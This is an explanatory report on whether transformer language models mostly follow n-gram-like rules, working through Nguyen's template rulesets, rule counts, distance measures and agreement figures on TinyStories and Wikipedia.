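# Do transformer language models mostly follow a small set of n-gram-like rules when generating text?

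## Background: next-token prediction, n-gram counts and the claim

A transformer language model is a neural network that writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and a program picks one. An n-gram model also predicts the next token, but it does so by counting how often short sequences of tokens occur in a body of text and turning the counts into probabilities. The inner workings of transformers, which date from 2017, are still hard to interpret, while n-gram models are a century old and anyone can read their counts. If a transformer's predictions mostly followed a few rules based on such counts, much of its behaviour would be easy to explain.

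### Predicting and writing

A language model predicts the next token from the tokens before it, which are called the context. *Large Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), uses the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four tokens. A model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. These probabilities form a next-token distribution; a real one covers tens of thousands of tokens. The network first computes a score for every token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials.

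The program generates text by picking a token from the distribution, adding it to the end of the context and running the network again. The method of picking is called decoding. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here "all". The same context then always produces the same text, which tends to be generic and repetitive, so people seldom use greedy decoding with large models. Sampling draws a token at random according to the distribution, so "the" would come up about a third of the time. Most systems first sharpen the distribution by dividing the scores by a number called the temperature. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. The tokens other than "all", which together hold 56% of the original probability, can be picked under plain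 sampling but not under greedy decoding.

During training, the network receives the preceding tokens at each position in an existing text and produces a probability distribution over the next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. Each prediction starts from the correct text, even if the network would have predicted the earlier tokens wrongly. When the model generates text, it continues from its own output.

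### What a transformer computes

Inside the network, each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe the vector at each position as a running total, called the residual stream, which every component reads from and adds its output to.

Attention moves information between positions. For position i, an attention head computes a weighted sum of vectors from that position and all earlier ones,

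output(i) = Σ α(i, j) · v(j), summed over all j ≤ i,

where v(j) is a vector derived from position j and the weights α(i, j) add up to 1. A weight is large when the vector at i matches the vector at j, in a sense of "matches" that the head acquires in training. Each layer has several heads working side by side. A feed-forward layer, also called an MLP, then processes each position separately, with the same weights everywhere. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the current position into scores for the next token.

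Attention can use information from thousands of tokens back, and predicting the next word often requires more than the last word or two. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys", four words earlier. A predictor with access only to "the cabinet" would probably assign a higher probability to "is" than to "are".

### Counting n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of n tokens. An n-gram model predicts the last one from the n−1 before it, and it estimates the probability by division:

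P(next token | last n−1 tokens) = count(last n−1 tokens followed by that token) / count(last n−1 tokens)

An n-gram model uses counts from a corpus to predict the next token from only the previous n−1 tokens. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a corpus of three sentences: "I am Sam", "Sam I am", and "I do not like green eggs and ham". The word "I" occurs three times and "am" follows it twice, so a 2-gram (or bigram) model gives "am" a probability of 2/3 after "I". It gives "Sam" a probability of 1/2 after "am", because "am" occurs twice and is followed by "Sam" once and by the end of the sentence once.

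The idea goes back to Andrei Markov, who in 1913 classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and predicted each from the one or two before it. Claude Shannon applied the method to English words in 1948. In the 1950s Noam Chomsky argued that such models could never fully account for human grammatical knowledge, and many linguists ignored statistical modelling for decades. Speech-recognition engineers brought n-grams back in the 1970s.

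Longer contexts improve predictions. Jurafsky and Martin measured the perplexity of models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next word. It was 962 for single-word frequencies, 170 for bigrams and 109 for trigrams.

But the counts quickly become sparse as sequences get longer. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words and a vocabulary of 29,066, which allows some 844 million two-word sequences and about 7 × 10¹⁷ four-word ones, nearly all of which never occur in the works. After "It cannot be", a 4-gram model of Shakespeare has only six possible continuations, and one of its sample sentences, "It cannot be but so", appears word for word in *King John*. Even the whole web is too small to give good estimates for entire sentences, because people keep writing new ones.

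Backoff is the usual remedy for contexts that never occur in the training data. If the context ends in "the tired dog" and those three words never occur together in the data, a backoff model looks up "tired dog" instead, then "dog", and if both fail it uses the overall frequency of each token. In the version used in this report, the model takes its whole next-token distribution from the longest recent context that occurs in the data. The textbook version, "stupid backoff", backs off separately for each candidate word. If the full n-gram has a count of zero, it shortens the context and multiplies the result by a fixed weight, typically 0.4, so its scores need not add up to 1.

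Even with backoff, an n-gram model cannot use counts for "the tired dog" to predict what follows "the weary hound", because it treats the two phrases as unrelated strings. Neural models represent words that occur in similar contexts by similar vectors, so they can apply what they learned about one word to another. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) points to evidence that transformers also compute n-gram probabilities.

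### What a transformer can represent, and what it learns

Svete and Cotterell (2024) proved in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models* that a transformer can in principle reproduce any n-gram model, giving every string exactly the same probability. Their simplest construction has one layer with n−1 attention heads. Each head puts all its weight on a different one of the last n−1 positions. Together the heads recover the last n−1 tokens, which the network uses to look up the next-token distribution in a table. Another construction uses n−1 layers with one head each and copies tokens forward one position per layer.

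The theorem covers transformers whose attention can give a token a weight of exactly zero, whereas the softmax attention in most working models gives every earlier token some weight. Svete and Cotterell conjecture that softmax attention can approximate n-gram models, at least where strings have a finite average length, but they do not prove it. The construction also needs a final vector with one entry for every possible context. For a trigram model with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that means 900 million entries, compared with 512 in the original transformer's vectors. Some n-gram models may have more compact encodings, but the proof does not provide them.

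So the result concerns what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, which training may never reach. Svete and Cotterell do not suggest that working models use these mechanisms. They also point out that quite different circuits can implement the same n-gram model, so checking where individual heads attend is not enough to tell whether a transformer has learned an n-gram model.

Svete, Borenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?*, generated random n-gram models over small alphabets and drew 50,000 training strings from each. They trained both transformers and classic counting methods on these strings, then used KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect match, to measure how far each result was from the n-gram model that generated the strings.

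| True n-gram model | Counting methods | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary probabilities, n = 6, 8 symbols | 3.0 | 67.1 |
| Arbitrary probabilities, n = 6, 16 symbols | 50.4 | 86.4 |
| Shared parameters, n = 12, 256 symbols | 58.2 to 89.9 across alphabet sizes; 89.9 here | 34.0 |

The transformers did far worse than counting when the probabilities were arbitrary, meaning that one context tells you nothing about another. They did much better than counting on the larger problems with shared parameters, where similar contexts have similar continuations. Natural language is surely closer to the second case, so the experiment does not rule out n-gram-like behaviour in ordinary language models. It suggests that transformers are poor at memorising arbitrary tables of counts, even when such a table is the right answer.

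Small transformers trained on real text can end up close to a lookup table. Nautilus' *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) describes work at the AI company Anthropic on a transformer reduced to one layer of attention heads. Given "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor", a head finds "Smith", because it associates "Doctor" with that kind of word. It then makes the token it associates with "Smith" more likely, which is "Smith" again. The head learns both associations in training, much as a bigram model would, but "Smith" can be anywhere earlier in the text. Adding a second layer produced induction heads, which can continue a pattern from the prompt even when its words are new to the model.

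### Nguyen's result and the four claims

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared transformers trained on simple children's stories and on Wikipedia with a collection of rules that predict the next token from training-data counts, using up to seven recent tokens. On held-out text, the rule whose distribution was closest to the model's had the same most probable token as the model 79% of the time for the stories and 68% for Wikipedia.

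The training loss gives a reason to expect some agreement between a model's predictions and n-gram counts. Suppose a context occurs k times in the training data and token t follows it k(t) times. These occurrences add −Σ k(t) log p(t) to the total loss, which is smallest when p(t) = k(t)/k, exactly the n-gram estimate. Training therefore pushes the model towards the counts for contexts that recur often. But the full context of a token deep inside a story has usually never occurred before, so this argument does not apply to it. The model has to rely on parts of the context, and the loss does not determine which parts.

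Nguyen writes that the best current models "go well beyond invoking N-gram rules", and gives the example of a request for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics. The claim that transformers mostly follow a small set of n-gram-like rules when generating text is stronger than his, and it has four parts that could be true or false separately.

Whether the rules are few depends on what one counts as a rule. "Look up the last three tokens" is a single instruction, or rule template, but applying it requires a table of every three-token sequence in the training data and what came next. For a large corpus, that table has millions of rows.

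**The rules cover most predictions.** Whether this is true depends on what counts as a match and which text is used. A rule that gives "all" a probability of 0.9 and "the" 0.1 has the same top token as the model in the example above, but text sampled from the rule would soon look different from the model's. Stories for small children are an easy test.

A rule can match a model's output even if nothing in the network resembles the rule. Nguyen calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations because he picks the best one for each token after seeing the model's prediction. With many rules to pick from, some matches will be due to chance. Better evidence that the model follows the rules would be a way to identify the right rule before seeing the prediction, or a component in the network that does the corresponding lookup and whose removal changes the prediction.

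The claim is about generated text, but Nguyen scored single predictions on existing stories, where the context is always the real story up to that point. During generation, each chosen token becomes part of the context, so a single disagreement between the rule and the model can make the two texts diverge.

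## What counts as an n-gram rule, and how small the set is

Backoff shortens a context by dropping the earliest words first, so it helps little when the rare word is a recent one. If "purple dog" never occurs in the training data, a backoff model shortens "the purple dog" to "dog", losing "the" as well as "purple". *A Generalized Language Model as the Combination of Skipped n-grams* (Pickhardt, Gottron and colleagues, 2014) introduces a method that can replace any word in the context with a wildcard and add up the counts for everything that fills the gap. It then combines all the resulting patterns with a fixed formula. This lowered perplexity by 3.1% to 12.7% compared with the standard n-gram method of the time, and by 25.7% when the training text was only 736 KB.

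Nguyen used wildcards too, but in his rules a token can also vanish from the context altogether.

### Keep, drop or wildcard

A rule template is a row of symbols, one for each recent token, with the symbol for the latest token on the right.

- `+` keeps the token.
- `-` drops it, and the tokens on either side close up.
- `*` replaces it with a wildcard, which matches any single token.

Tokens further back than the template reaches count as dropped. Applying the template to a context produces a search pattern, and the rule's next-token distribution is

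P(t | context) = count(pattern followed by t) / count(pattern followed by any token)

where the counts come from the whole training set. A template together with these counts is an n-gram rule. It gives a distribution for any context whose pattern occurs at least once in the training data. A template made up only of `+` symbols is an ordinary n-gram model.

Nguyen's own illustration is the context "the tired dog". Suppose that only "slept", "barked" and "ran" ever come next, with these invented counts:

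| Template | Pattern | slept | barked | ran | Total | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `+++` | the tired dog | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 |
| `+*+` | the * dog | 60 | 90 | 50 | 200 | 0.30, 0.45, 0.25 |
| `+-+` | the dog | 80 | 200 | 120 | 400 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 |

The wildcard row includes the ten occurrences of "the tired dog", so the other 190 come from phrases such as "the brown dog". The last row counts different passages, in which "the" comes directly before "dog". The most probable next word is "slept" under the first rule and "barked" under the other two. The first rule uses the most context, but it is based on only ten sentences, so its 0.80 could easily be due to chance.

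Nguyen modelled the three symbols loosely on attention. Keeping a token corresponds to attending to it, and dropping it corresponds to not attending to it. The wildcard represents cases where a word's identity matters little. For example, a model's prediction after "the tired dog" might hardly change if "tired" became "brown" or "furry". The parallel is rough, partly because attention weights come in degrees, while a template either keeps a token or doesn't. Transformers also usually have information about token positions, so a head that gives "tired" no weight can still use the fact that "the" is two places before "dog". This is closer to the pattern "the * dog" than to "the dog", which is the pattern that dropping "tired" would produce. These differences don't affect Nguyen's measurements, because he compared the rules only with the model's outputs.

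The definition sets no minimum number of matches, so it covers more than the word "rule" suggests. Nguyen shows the closest rule for each token of one children's story, using only ordinary n-gram lookups. At one full stop, the closest rule keeps only the full stop itself, which has about 3.3 million matches. The rule is in effect a statistic about how sentences in such stories begin. After ", and hills. One day", the closest rule keeps all six tokens, a pattern that occurs only once in the training set. That rule gives a probability of 1 to whichever token came next in that one sentence, which makes it much more like a quotation.

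### The three rulesets

Nguyen grouped the rules into three rulesets, each containing the one before. A limit M sets how many recent tokens a template can cover.

The suffix ruleset contains only templates made of `+` symbols, so its rules use the last token, the last two, and so on up to the last M. The backoff model from the previous section always uses the longest of these rules that has a match. The subgram ruleset also allows `-`, so a rule can keep any subset of the last M tokens. The "all" ruleset adds wildcards. Every ruleset includes the rule that keeps nothing and gives each token its overall frequency.

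With M = 3, the context "the tired dog" has 13 distinct rules:

| Template | Pattern | Smallest ruleset containing it |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | none: overall frequencies | suffix |
| `+` | dog | suffix |
| `++` | tired dog | suffix |
| `+++` | the tired dog | suffix |
| `+-` | tired | subgram |
| `++-` | the tired | subgram |
| `+-+` | the dog | subgram |
| `+--` | the | subgram |
| `+*` | tired * | all |
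| `++*` | the tired * | all |
| `+*+` | the * dog | all |
| `+-*` | the * | all |
| `+**` | the * * | all |

Several of these templates are odd as descriptions of English. The template `+-` gives the distribution of what follows "tired", as though "dog" were not there. The template `+**` gives the distribution of what comes three places after "the", which can hardly be informative. They are in the set because it contains every combination of the symbols.

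### How many rules there are

Seven tokens with three possible symbols each allow 3⁷ = 2,187 templates, but many of them produce the same rule. A wildcard at the far end matches anything, so it can be removed until the furthest token in use is a kept one. In the gap after a kept token, the rule depends on the number of wildcards, regardless of their order among the dropped tokens. For example, both `+-*+` and `+*-+` turn "the old tired dog" into the pattern "the * dog".

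To count the distinct rules, split each template into blocks that start at a kept token and run up to the next one. A block of b tokens has b distinct versions, because it can contain anything from 0 to b−1 wildcards. Let a(L) be the number of distinct rules whose furthest kept token is exactly L places back. If the first block is b tokens long, there are a(L−b) ways to fill in the rest, so

a(L) = 1·a(L−1) + 2·a(L−2) + … + L·a(0), with a(0) = 1.

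The 1 at the start stands for the rule that keeps no tokens. For L = 1 to 7, the formula gives 1, 3, 8, 21, 55, 144 and 377. The ruleset for a limit M contains all rules up to length M, so its size is the running total. The suffix ruleset has M + 1 rules, and the subgram ruleset has 2ᴹ, one for each selection of tokens to keep.

| Limit M | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
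| Suffix | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Subgram | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| All | 2 | 5 | 13 | 34 | 89 | 233 | 610 |

In the bottom row, each total from the third onwards is three times the previous one minus the one before that, so the total for M = 7 is 3 × 233 − 89 = 610. Nguyen gives the same totals up to M = 6 but prints 378 for M = 7, and the NeurIPS version still has that figure. He probably counted the 377 rules that reach back exactly seven tokens, added the empty rule and forgot the shorter ones. The error seems to affect only the printed number, since his examples for M = 7 include short rules, such as one that keeps only the last token, "white", in a Wikipedia list of swallow species.

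### Templates and count tables

A few hundred templates would fit on a few printed pages. The count tables they rely on are much larger, and their size depends on the training data.

A rule that uses seven tokens of context needs counts for sequences of eight tokens, the seven and the one that follows. A program can get the counts for rules with wildcards by adding up rows of the ordinary tables, so all 610 rules draw on eight tables, for sequences of one to eight tokens. Each table has at most one row for every position in the training text, so together they have at most eight times as many rows as the text has tokens. That limit is 3.8 billion rows for TinyStories, the 480-million-token collection of children's stories that Nguyen used, and 35 billion for his Wikipedia training set, which has 4.4 billion tokens. The real numbers are lower because sequences repeat, especially short ones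 in simple stories.

How much lower depends on the text and on the length of the sequences. In *Class-Based n-gram Models of Natural Language*, Brown, deSouza and colleagues (1992) counted 14.5 million distinct two-word sequences and 75.3 million distinct three-word sequences in 366 million words of English. About 71% of the distinct three-word sequences occurred only once. They estimated that about one in seven of the three-word sequences in a new sample of English would still not be among those they had counted.

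Restricting the vocabulary reduces the number of rules less than one might expect. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) used a version of TinyStories cut down to its 2,000 most frequent words. This version still contained about 1.1 million different two-word contexts, each with its own next-word distribution, although a single template, "look up the last two words", covers all of them.

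At the other extreme, a single template can have a table of almost any size. In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built a system that always uses the longest context with a match in a collection of 5 trillion tokens. The system finds its counts by searching an index, but they estimated that an explicit table would need at least 2 quadrillion rows. They also note that people often measure an n-gram model's size by its number of distinct n-grams, and by that measure a model with one template can be enormous.

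Changing only the table is the easiest way to see what the procedure and the table each contribute. In *The COUNT*, Magnusson, Smith and Koh (2026) trained transformers that receive n-gram statistics as an extra input. One fixed backoff formula produces these statistics from a table of n-grams up to six tokens long. They kept only contexts that occurred at least 265 times and the 32 most frequent next tokens for each, but the table still took up 797 GB, compared with about 3 GB for the study's largest network at two bytes per parameter. They then mixed in smaller tables counted from mathematical, biomedical or legal text, giving them a weight of 25%. This lowered the average loss on tasks from each field with no change to the formula or the network's weights.

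Magnusson and colleagues also found that an ordinary transformer needs 46% to 89% more training computation to reach the same validation loss as one with the table. Networks of up to about a billion parameters apparently need a lot of computation to learn such counts, or learn only some of them. They could hardly store the counts row by row. Nguyen's main TinyStories model, for example, has 160 million parameters, while the tables could have up to 3.8 billion rows. If such a model reproduces the distributions in the tables, it must be computing them from something more compact or getting only the common ones right.

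Whether the set is small enough depends on the purpose of the claim. Nguyen asked how a model uses its context, so templates are the right thing to count. If a few hundred templates covered most predictions, the model's predictions would usually depend on the context in a simple way, even if nobody had looked inside the tables. For this purpose, 610 is fairly small, though 8 would be much more impressive. The difference matters when the match comes from choosing the best rule for each token.

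The claim usually also suggests that a person could read the rules and know roughly what the model will write. That person would need the tables as well as the list of templates, because the templates alone are not enough to complete "the tired dog". The tables are on the scale of the training text itself, so in this sense the set is not small, however closely the rules agree with the model. High agreement would still be informative, because it would connect the model's predictions to countable facts about its training data.

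### Where the definition stops

"N-gram-like" is looser than Nguyen's definition, and widening the term makes it easier to defend the claim that transformers mostly follow such rules. A reasonable test for whether a rule is n-gram-like is whether a simple program could check its condition by matching tokens against a fixed list and then get the prediction from counts.

Word classes pass this test. In "the * dog", the wildcard also matches "the hot dog", and the text that follows "the hot dog" has little in common with what follows "the tired dog". A wildcard restricted to adjectives describing animals would do better, but Nguyen's templates have no symbol for it. Brown and colleagues showed how to find such classes from counts alone. They put each of the 1,000 most frequent words in its own class, then added the remaining words one at a time. After each addition, they merged the two classes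 whose merger lost the least information about which classes follow which. The days of the week ended up in the same class. Members of a class are not perfect substitutes, since, as Brown and colleagues note, people rarely say "Thank God it's Thursday!"

Using word classes makes the tables smaller but the list of templates longer. With 1,000 classes, a three-word class model has about a billion independent parameters, while the vocabulary of 260,741 words allows 18 quadrillion three-word sequences. But if Nguyen's templates had a fourth symbol, for "any word of the same class as this one", each block in the derivation above could start in two ways, and the number of distinct rules for M = 7 would rise from 610 to 7,953. The classes would also have to be the same for every prediction, because almost any prediction would fit some rule if someone could define a new class for each context after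 seeing what the model predicts.

Distant tokens are harder for the templates to handle, although a simple program could look for one. In the earlier example, "the keys to the cabinet", "keys" is close enough to the verb for a rule with M = 7. In "the keys to the old wooden cabinet in the hall", it is nine places back, so no such rule can use it. Raising the limit only partly solves the problem, because each wildcard stands for exactly one token. The pattern "keys * * *" matches "keys" only when it is four places back, so every distance needs its own template. The number of templates also grows by a factor of about 2.6 for each extra token, reaching 165,580,141 for M = 20. Skip-gram rules avoid this because they apply when one item occurs anywhere earlier and another occurs now. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues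 (2025) give the example of a Canadian city followed at some point by "speaks", which makes "English" more likely. It is reasonable to call such a rule n-gram-like, but none of Nguyen's rulesets include it, so his agreement figures are not evidence for it.

Rules about meaning fail the test. Suppose a girl's kitten has run away in a story, and a later sentence begins "She felt very". "Sad" is likely because of the loss, but the story could have conveyed that loss in countless ways, with no particular word in any particular place. Applying a rule such as "after a loss, predict a word for sadness" would therefore require a person or another language model to recognise the loss, which is nearly all of the task. If such rules were allowed, the single rule "predict what an experienced reader would expect" would cover everything.

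Nguyen speculates that larger models may apply higher-order rules, based on statistics about categories of words instead of individual tokens. He leaves open whether anyone could write down a correct and compact set of these rules.

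## How often the best-matching rule agrees with the model

Nguyen's figures of 79% for children's stories and 68% for Wikipedia are averages over about 42,000 comparisons, one for each token of text that was not in the training data.

1. Run the transformer on the text so far and record its next-token distribution.
2. Apply every template in the ruleset to the most recent tokens. Each pattern that occurs in the training data gives a next-token distribution of its own.
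3. Measure how far each of these distributions is from the model's, and keep the rule with the smallest distance. This is the optimal rule for that context.
4. Check whether the optimal rule and the model have the same most probable token.

Top-1 agreement is the share of tokens that pass the last check. The procedure doesn't use the word that actually comes next in the text, so a rule and a model can agree on a word and both be wrong. With all 610 rules for M = 7, up to 13 million distances must be computed for the stories alone.

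### Measuring the distance

Nguyen's main measure for step 3 is the variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

d(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p(t) − q(t)|, summed over every token t in the vocabulary.

The total variation distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common. The formula includes a factor of ½ because any probability missing from one token appears at another, so the sum of absolute differences counts it twice.

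Suppose that after "the tired dog" a transformer gives "slept" a probability of 0.45, "barked" 0.40 and "ran" 0.15. The three rules worked out earlier for this context compare with it as follows:

| Pattern | slept | barked | ran | Variational distance | Same top token as the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the tired dog | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | yes |
| the * dog | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.15 | no |
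| the dog | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | no |

For "the tired dog", the differences are 0.35, 0.30 and 0.05. They add up to 0.70, and half of that is 0.35.

The closest of the three rules is "the * dog". Its distribution overlaps the model's by 85%, but its top token is "barked" and the model's is "slept", so it counts as a miss. "The tired dog" would count as a match, even though it gives "slept" a much higher probability than any other word, while the model gives its top two words nearly equal probability. Top-1 agreement doesn't measure how much two distributions differ, and a small shift between the two leading words can change the result. Variational distance measures the size of the difference, regardless of which tokens it affects.

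The distance needed for a rule and the model to have different top tokens depends on the model's lead, the gap in probability between its two most probable tokens. Felicio (2026) proves in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* that the top tokens of two distributions can differ only if the variational distance is at least half the lead. In the dog example the lead is 0.05, so a distance of 0.025 is enough. But if a model gives "time" a probability of 0.99 after "Once upon a", the lead is at least 0.98, and any rule at a distance below 0.49 must also rank "time" first. An average over a whole story therefore includes both tokens where even a crude rule must agree with the model and tokens where a very good rule can disagree.

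Nguyen also selected rules by the L-infinity distance, which is the largest difference at any single token:

d∞(p, q) = max |p(t) − q(t)|, taken over every token t.

In the dog example, this gives the same three numbers as the variational distance. The two measures are always equal with three tokens, because either one token gains what the other two lose or the reverse. With a real vocabulary they can differ greatly. If, after "a girl named", a model spread its probability evenly over 100 names and a rule spread its own evenly over 100 different names, the L-infinity distance would be 0.01 and the variational distance would be 1. Nguyen mainly used the variational distance because the L-infinity distance fails in this way when both distributions are flat. For trained models, though, selecting rules by L-infinity distance gives slightly higher top-1 agreement. This is probably because the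 largest difference is usually at one of the most likely tokens, so hundreds of tiny differences among unlikely tokens no longer affect the choice.

KL divergence would be awkward here because, measured from the model to the rule, it is infinite whenever the rule gives zero probability to a token that the model gives nonzero probability. Most rules give zero probability to most of the vocabulary, since only a limited number of tokens followed the pattern in the training data.

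Top-1 agreement has to account for ties. If a pattern occurs twice and a different token follows each time, the rule has two top tokens. Nguyen divides the number of top tokens that the rule and the model share by the number of distinct top tokens across both. If the model's single top token is one of the rule's two, this counts as half a match.

### Agreement on stories and on Wikipedia

Nguyen trained his 160-million-parameter model for four passes over TinyStories and tested it on 100 random stories from the validation set, about 22,000 tokens. GPT-4 generated the stories from templated prompts, which probably makes them more regular than human writing. For Wikipedia, he trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model for one pass and tested it on ten sequences of 2,048 tokens.

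This is the top-1 agreement for the stories, in percent, with rules selected by variational distance:

| Limit M | Backoff | Suffix | Subgram | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 44.4 | 44.5 | 44.8 |
| 3 | 48.7 | 52.2 | 53.1 | 54.3 |
| 4 | 52.7 | 57.9 | 60.0 | 62.4 |
| 5 | 54.6 | 61.5 | 64.8 | 68.8 |
| 6 | 55.9 | 63.8 | 68.5 | 74.0 |
| 7 | 56.7 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 78.0 |

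Selecting by L-infinity raises the last figure to 78.9%, which is the 79% in the abstract. The figures for Wikipedia, also selected by L-infinity, are lower throughout:

| Limit M | Backoff | Suffix | Subgram | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| 2 | 36.8 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| 3 | 42.9 | 47.1 | 48.3 | 49.8 |
| 4 | 43.9 | 50.3 | 52.7 | 55.5 |
| 5 | 43.7 | 51.5 | 55.5 | 60.3 |
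| 6 | 43.8 | 52.3 | 57.6 | 64.3 |
| 7 | 43.9 | 52.7 | 59.0 | 67.7 |

With variational distance, the last Wikipedia figure is 65.0%. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* summarizes Nguyen's result as a range of 68% to 79%, depending on the dataset and the procedure for finding the optimal rule. The procedure matters much less than the dataset, since switching distance measures changes the result by 0.9 points on the stories and 2.7 on Wikipedia.

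At M = 1 a rule can use either the last token or the overall token frequencies, and the last token is nearly always the better choice. So a bigram table gives the same top prediction as the model for 30% of the tokens in the stories and 24% in Wikipedia.

Longer contexts soon stop helping the backoff model, which gains nothing on Wikipedia after M = 4. A sequence of five or more tokens from a new article often has no match in the training data, or only one or two matches, whose continuations can easily be untypical.

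With the full ruleset, agreement still rises by 4.0 points on the stories and 3.4 on Wikipedia from M = 6 to M = 7, so it would probably rise further at M = 8. On the stories at M = 7, allowing rules to drop tokens adds 5.5 points, and allowing wildcards adds another 6.9. At M = 3 these changes add only 0.9 and 1.2 points, so the more elaborate templates help mainly when the context is long, which is also when there are many more of them.

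Some of the improvement comes from how the rule is chosen. At M = 7, the suffix ruleset and the backoff model use the same eight rules, and the suffix ruleset scores about nine points higher on both datasets only because Nguyen picks the rule after seeing the transformer's prediction.

Chance variation in the test texts is a smaller concern. If tokens were independent, the margin of error would be about half a percentage point either way. The actual margin is larger because one unusual story or article affects hundreds of tokens, and there are only ten Wikipedia sequences. Even so, the differences between the rulesets are large enough that a different sample would be unlikely to reverse them.

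The lower Wikipedia figures are harder to explain. Nguyen mentions two opposing effects: encyclopedia text is more complex, but the larger training set contains more n-grams, so more rules find a match. The two models also differ in size and number of passes over the data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text.

### Agreement with the model and accuracy on the text

The model's top token is the actual next token 69.6% of the time on the validation stories and 54.9% of the time on Wikipedia. The optimal rule therefore matches the model's top token more often than the model predicts the actual next token. For this reason, Nguyen calls the rule's agreement with the model "perhaps a remarkably high figure".

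The comparison is a little unfair to the model, which has to predict the next word without seeing it, while the rule is chosen using the distribution it has to match. Still, it shows that the agreement can't all come from easy tokens that any two good predictors would get right. Even if the rule agreed with the model at every token where the model is right, that would account for only 69.6 of the 78.0 points on the stories. The remaining 8.4 points or so must come from tokens where the rule and the model predict the same word but the text has a different one. Such tokens make up at least a quarter of the model's misses on the stories and, by the same calculation, at least 28% on Wikipedia. The real shares are probably higher, since the rule surely disagrees with some of the model's correct predictions too.

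### How much of the distribution matches

Even the optimal rules leave a considerable distance. These are the averages at M = 7, with each column using the rules that are closest by that column's own measure:

| | Stories, variational | Stories, L-infinity | Wikipedia, variational | Wikipedia, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backoff | 0.466 | 0.382 | 0.600 | 0.405 |
| Suffix | 0.381 | 0.267 | 0.483 | 0.238 |
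| Subgram | 0.335 | 0.225 | 0.440 | 0.198 |
| All | 0.274 | 0.170 | 0.388 | 0.150 |

With the full ruleset, an average of 27% of the optimal rule's probability on the stories, and 39% on Wikipedia, would have to move to other tokens to match the model's distribution. With rules limited to one token of context (M = 1), the averages are 73.8% and 76.8%, so longer rules come much closer to the model's whole distribution, as well as to its top token.

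The L-infinity distance misleadingly suggests that the rules fit Wikipedia better than the stories (0.150 against 0.170), while the variational distance is clearly worse on Wikipedia. Next-token distributions on Wikipedia are probably flatter, because more words are plausible at each point, and L-infinity makes flat distributions look alike. The 67.7% agreement on Wikipedia is for rules selected by L-infinity. Rules selected by variational distance have 65.0% agreement and a distance of 0.388.

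The variational distance has a practical meaning in speculative decoding, where a fast model proposes each token and a slower model accepts or rejects it, so that the finished text has the same statistics as if the slower model had worked alone. When the models sample their tokens, the probability of acceptance is exactly one minus the variational distance, as Felicio notes. If the optimal rule could propose tokens to Nguyen's models, they would accept about 73% of them on the stories and 61% on Wikipedia. No real system could do this, because finding the optimal rule requires the slower model's distribution. Under greedy decoding, the slower model accepts a token only if it matches its own top token, so the corresponding figures are the agreement rates of 78% and 65%.

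Top-1 agreement therefore makes the fit look somewhat better than the whole distribution does, and in principle it can be much more misleading. Nguyen describes an extreme ruleset with one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each giving that token a probability of 1 whatever the context. The optimal rule would always be the one for the model's top token, so agreement would be 100%, although the rules contain no information about language. The problem shows up in the rules' distance from the model. In the dog example, a rule that always predicts "slept" is 0.55 from the model, nearly four times as far as "the * dog". If a model divides its probability evenly among n tokens, any rule that gives one token a probability of 1 is at a distance of at least (n − 1)/n, which is already 0.5 for two tokens. Nguyen reports the falling distances to show that his larger rulesets do not improve agreement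 just by including rules like these.

His real rulesets do contain rules that give all the probability to one token, because their pattern has only a single match. Felicio's measurements give a rough idea of how much such rules might inflate the agreement. She compared 19 open models with 802 copies altered by rounding weights, deleting weights and similar methods. In the median case, the share of tokens where the copy had a different top token was 1.05 times the average variational distance. At a distance of 0.274, a copy would be expected to differ from the original at about 29% of tokens, but the optimal rules for the stories differ from the model at only 22%. On Wikipedia, the ratio would give 41%, and the actual figure is 35%. The comparison is only rough, since lookup tables may not behave like damaged networks. Still, the gap is what one would expect if some rules have the right top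 token but give it far too much probability.

### One story, token by token

Nguyen shows the optimal rule for each prediction in the opening of a validation story about a rhinoceros named Roxy, using the full ruleset with M = 7. The rule and the model have different top tokens for 7 of the 55 predictions. With the suffix ruleset, they disagree about twice as often.

The first few tokens of a story are easy to predict. About two thirds of the stories in the training set begin with "Once", and 88% of those continue with "upon", so the model and any reasonable lookup both give the most probable word here.

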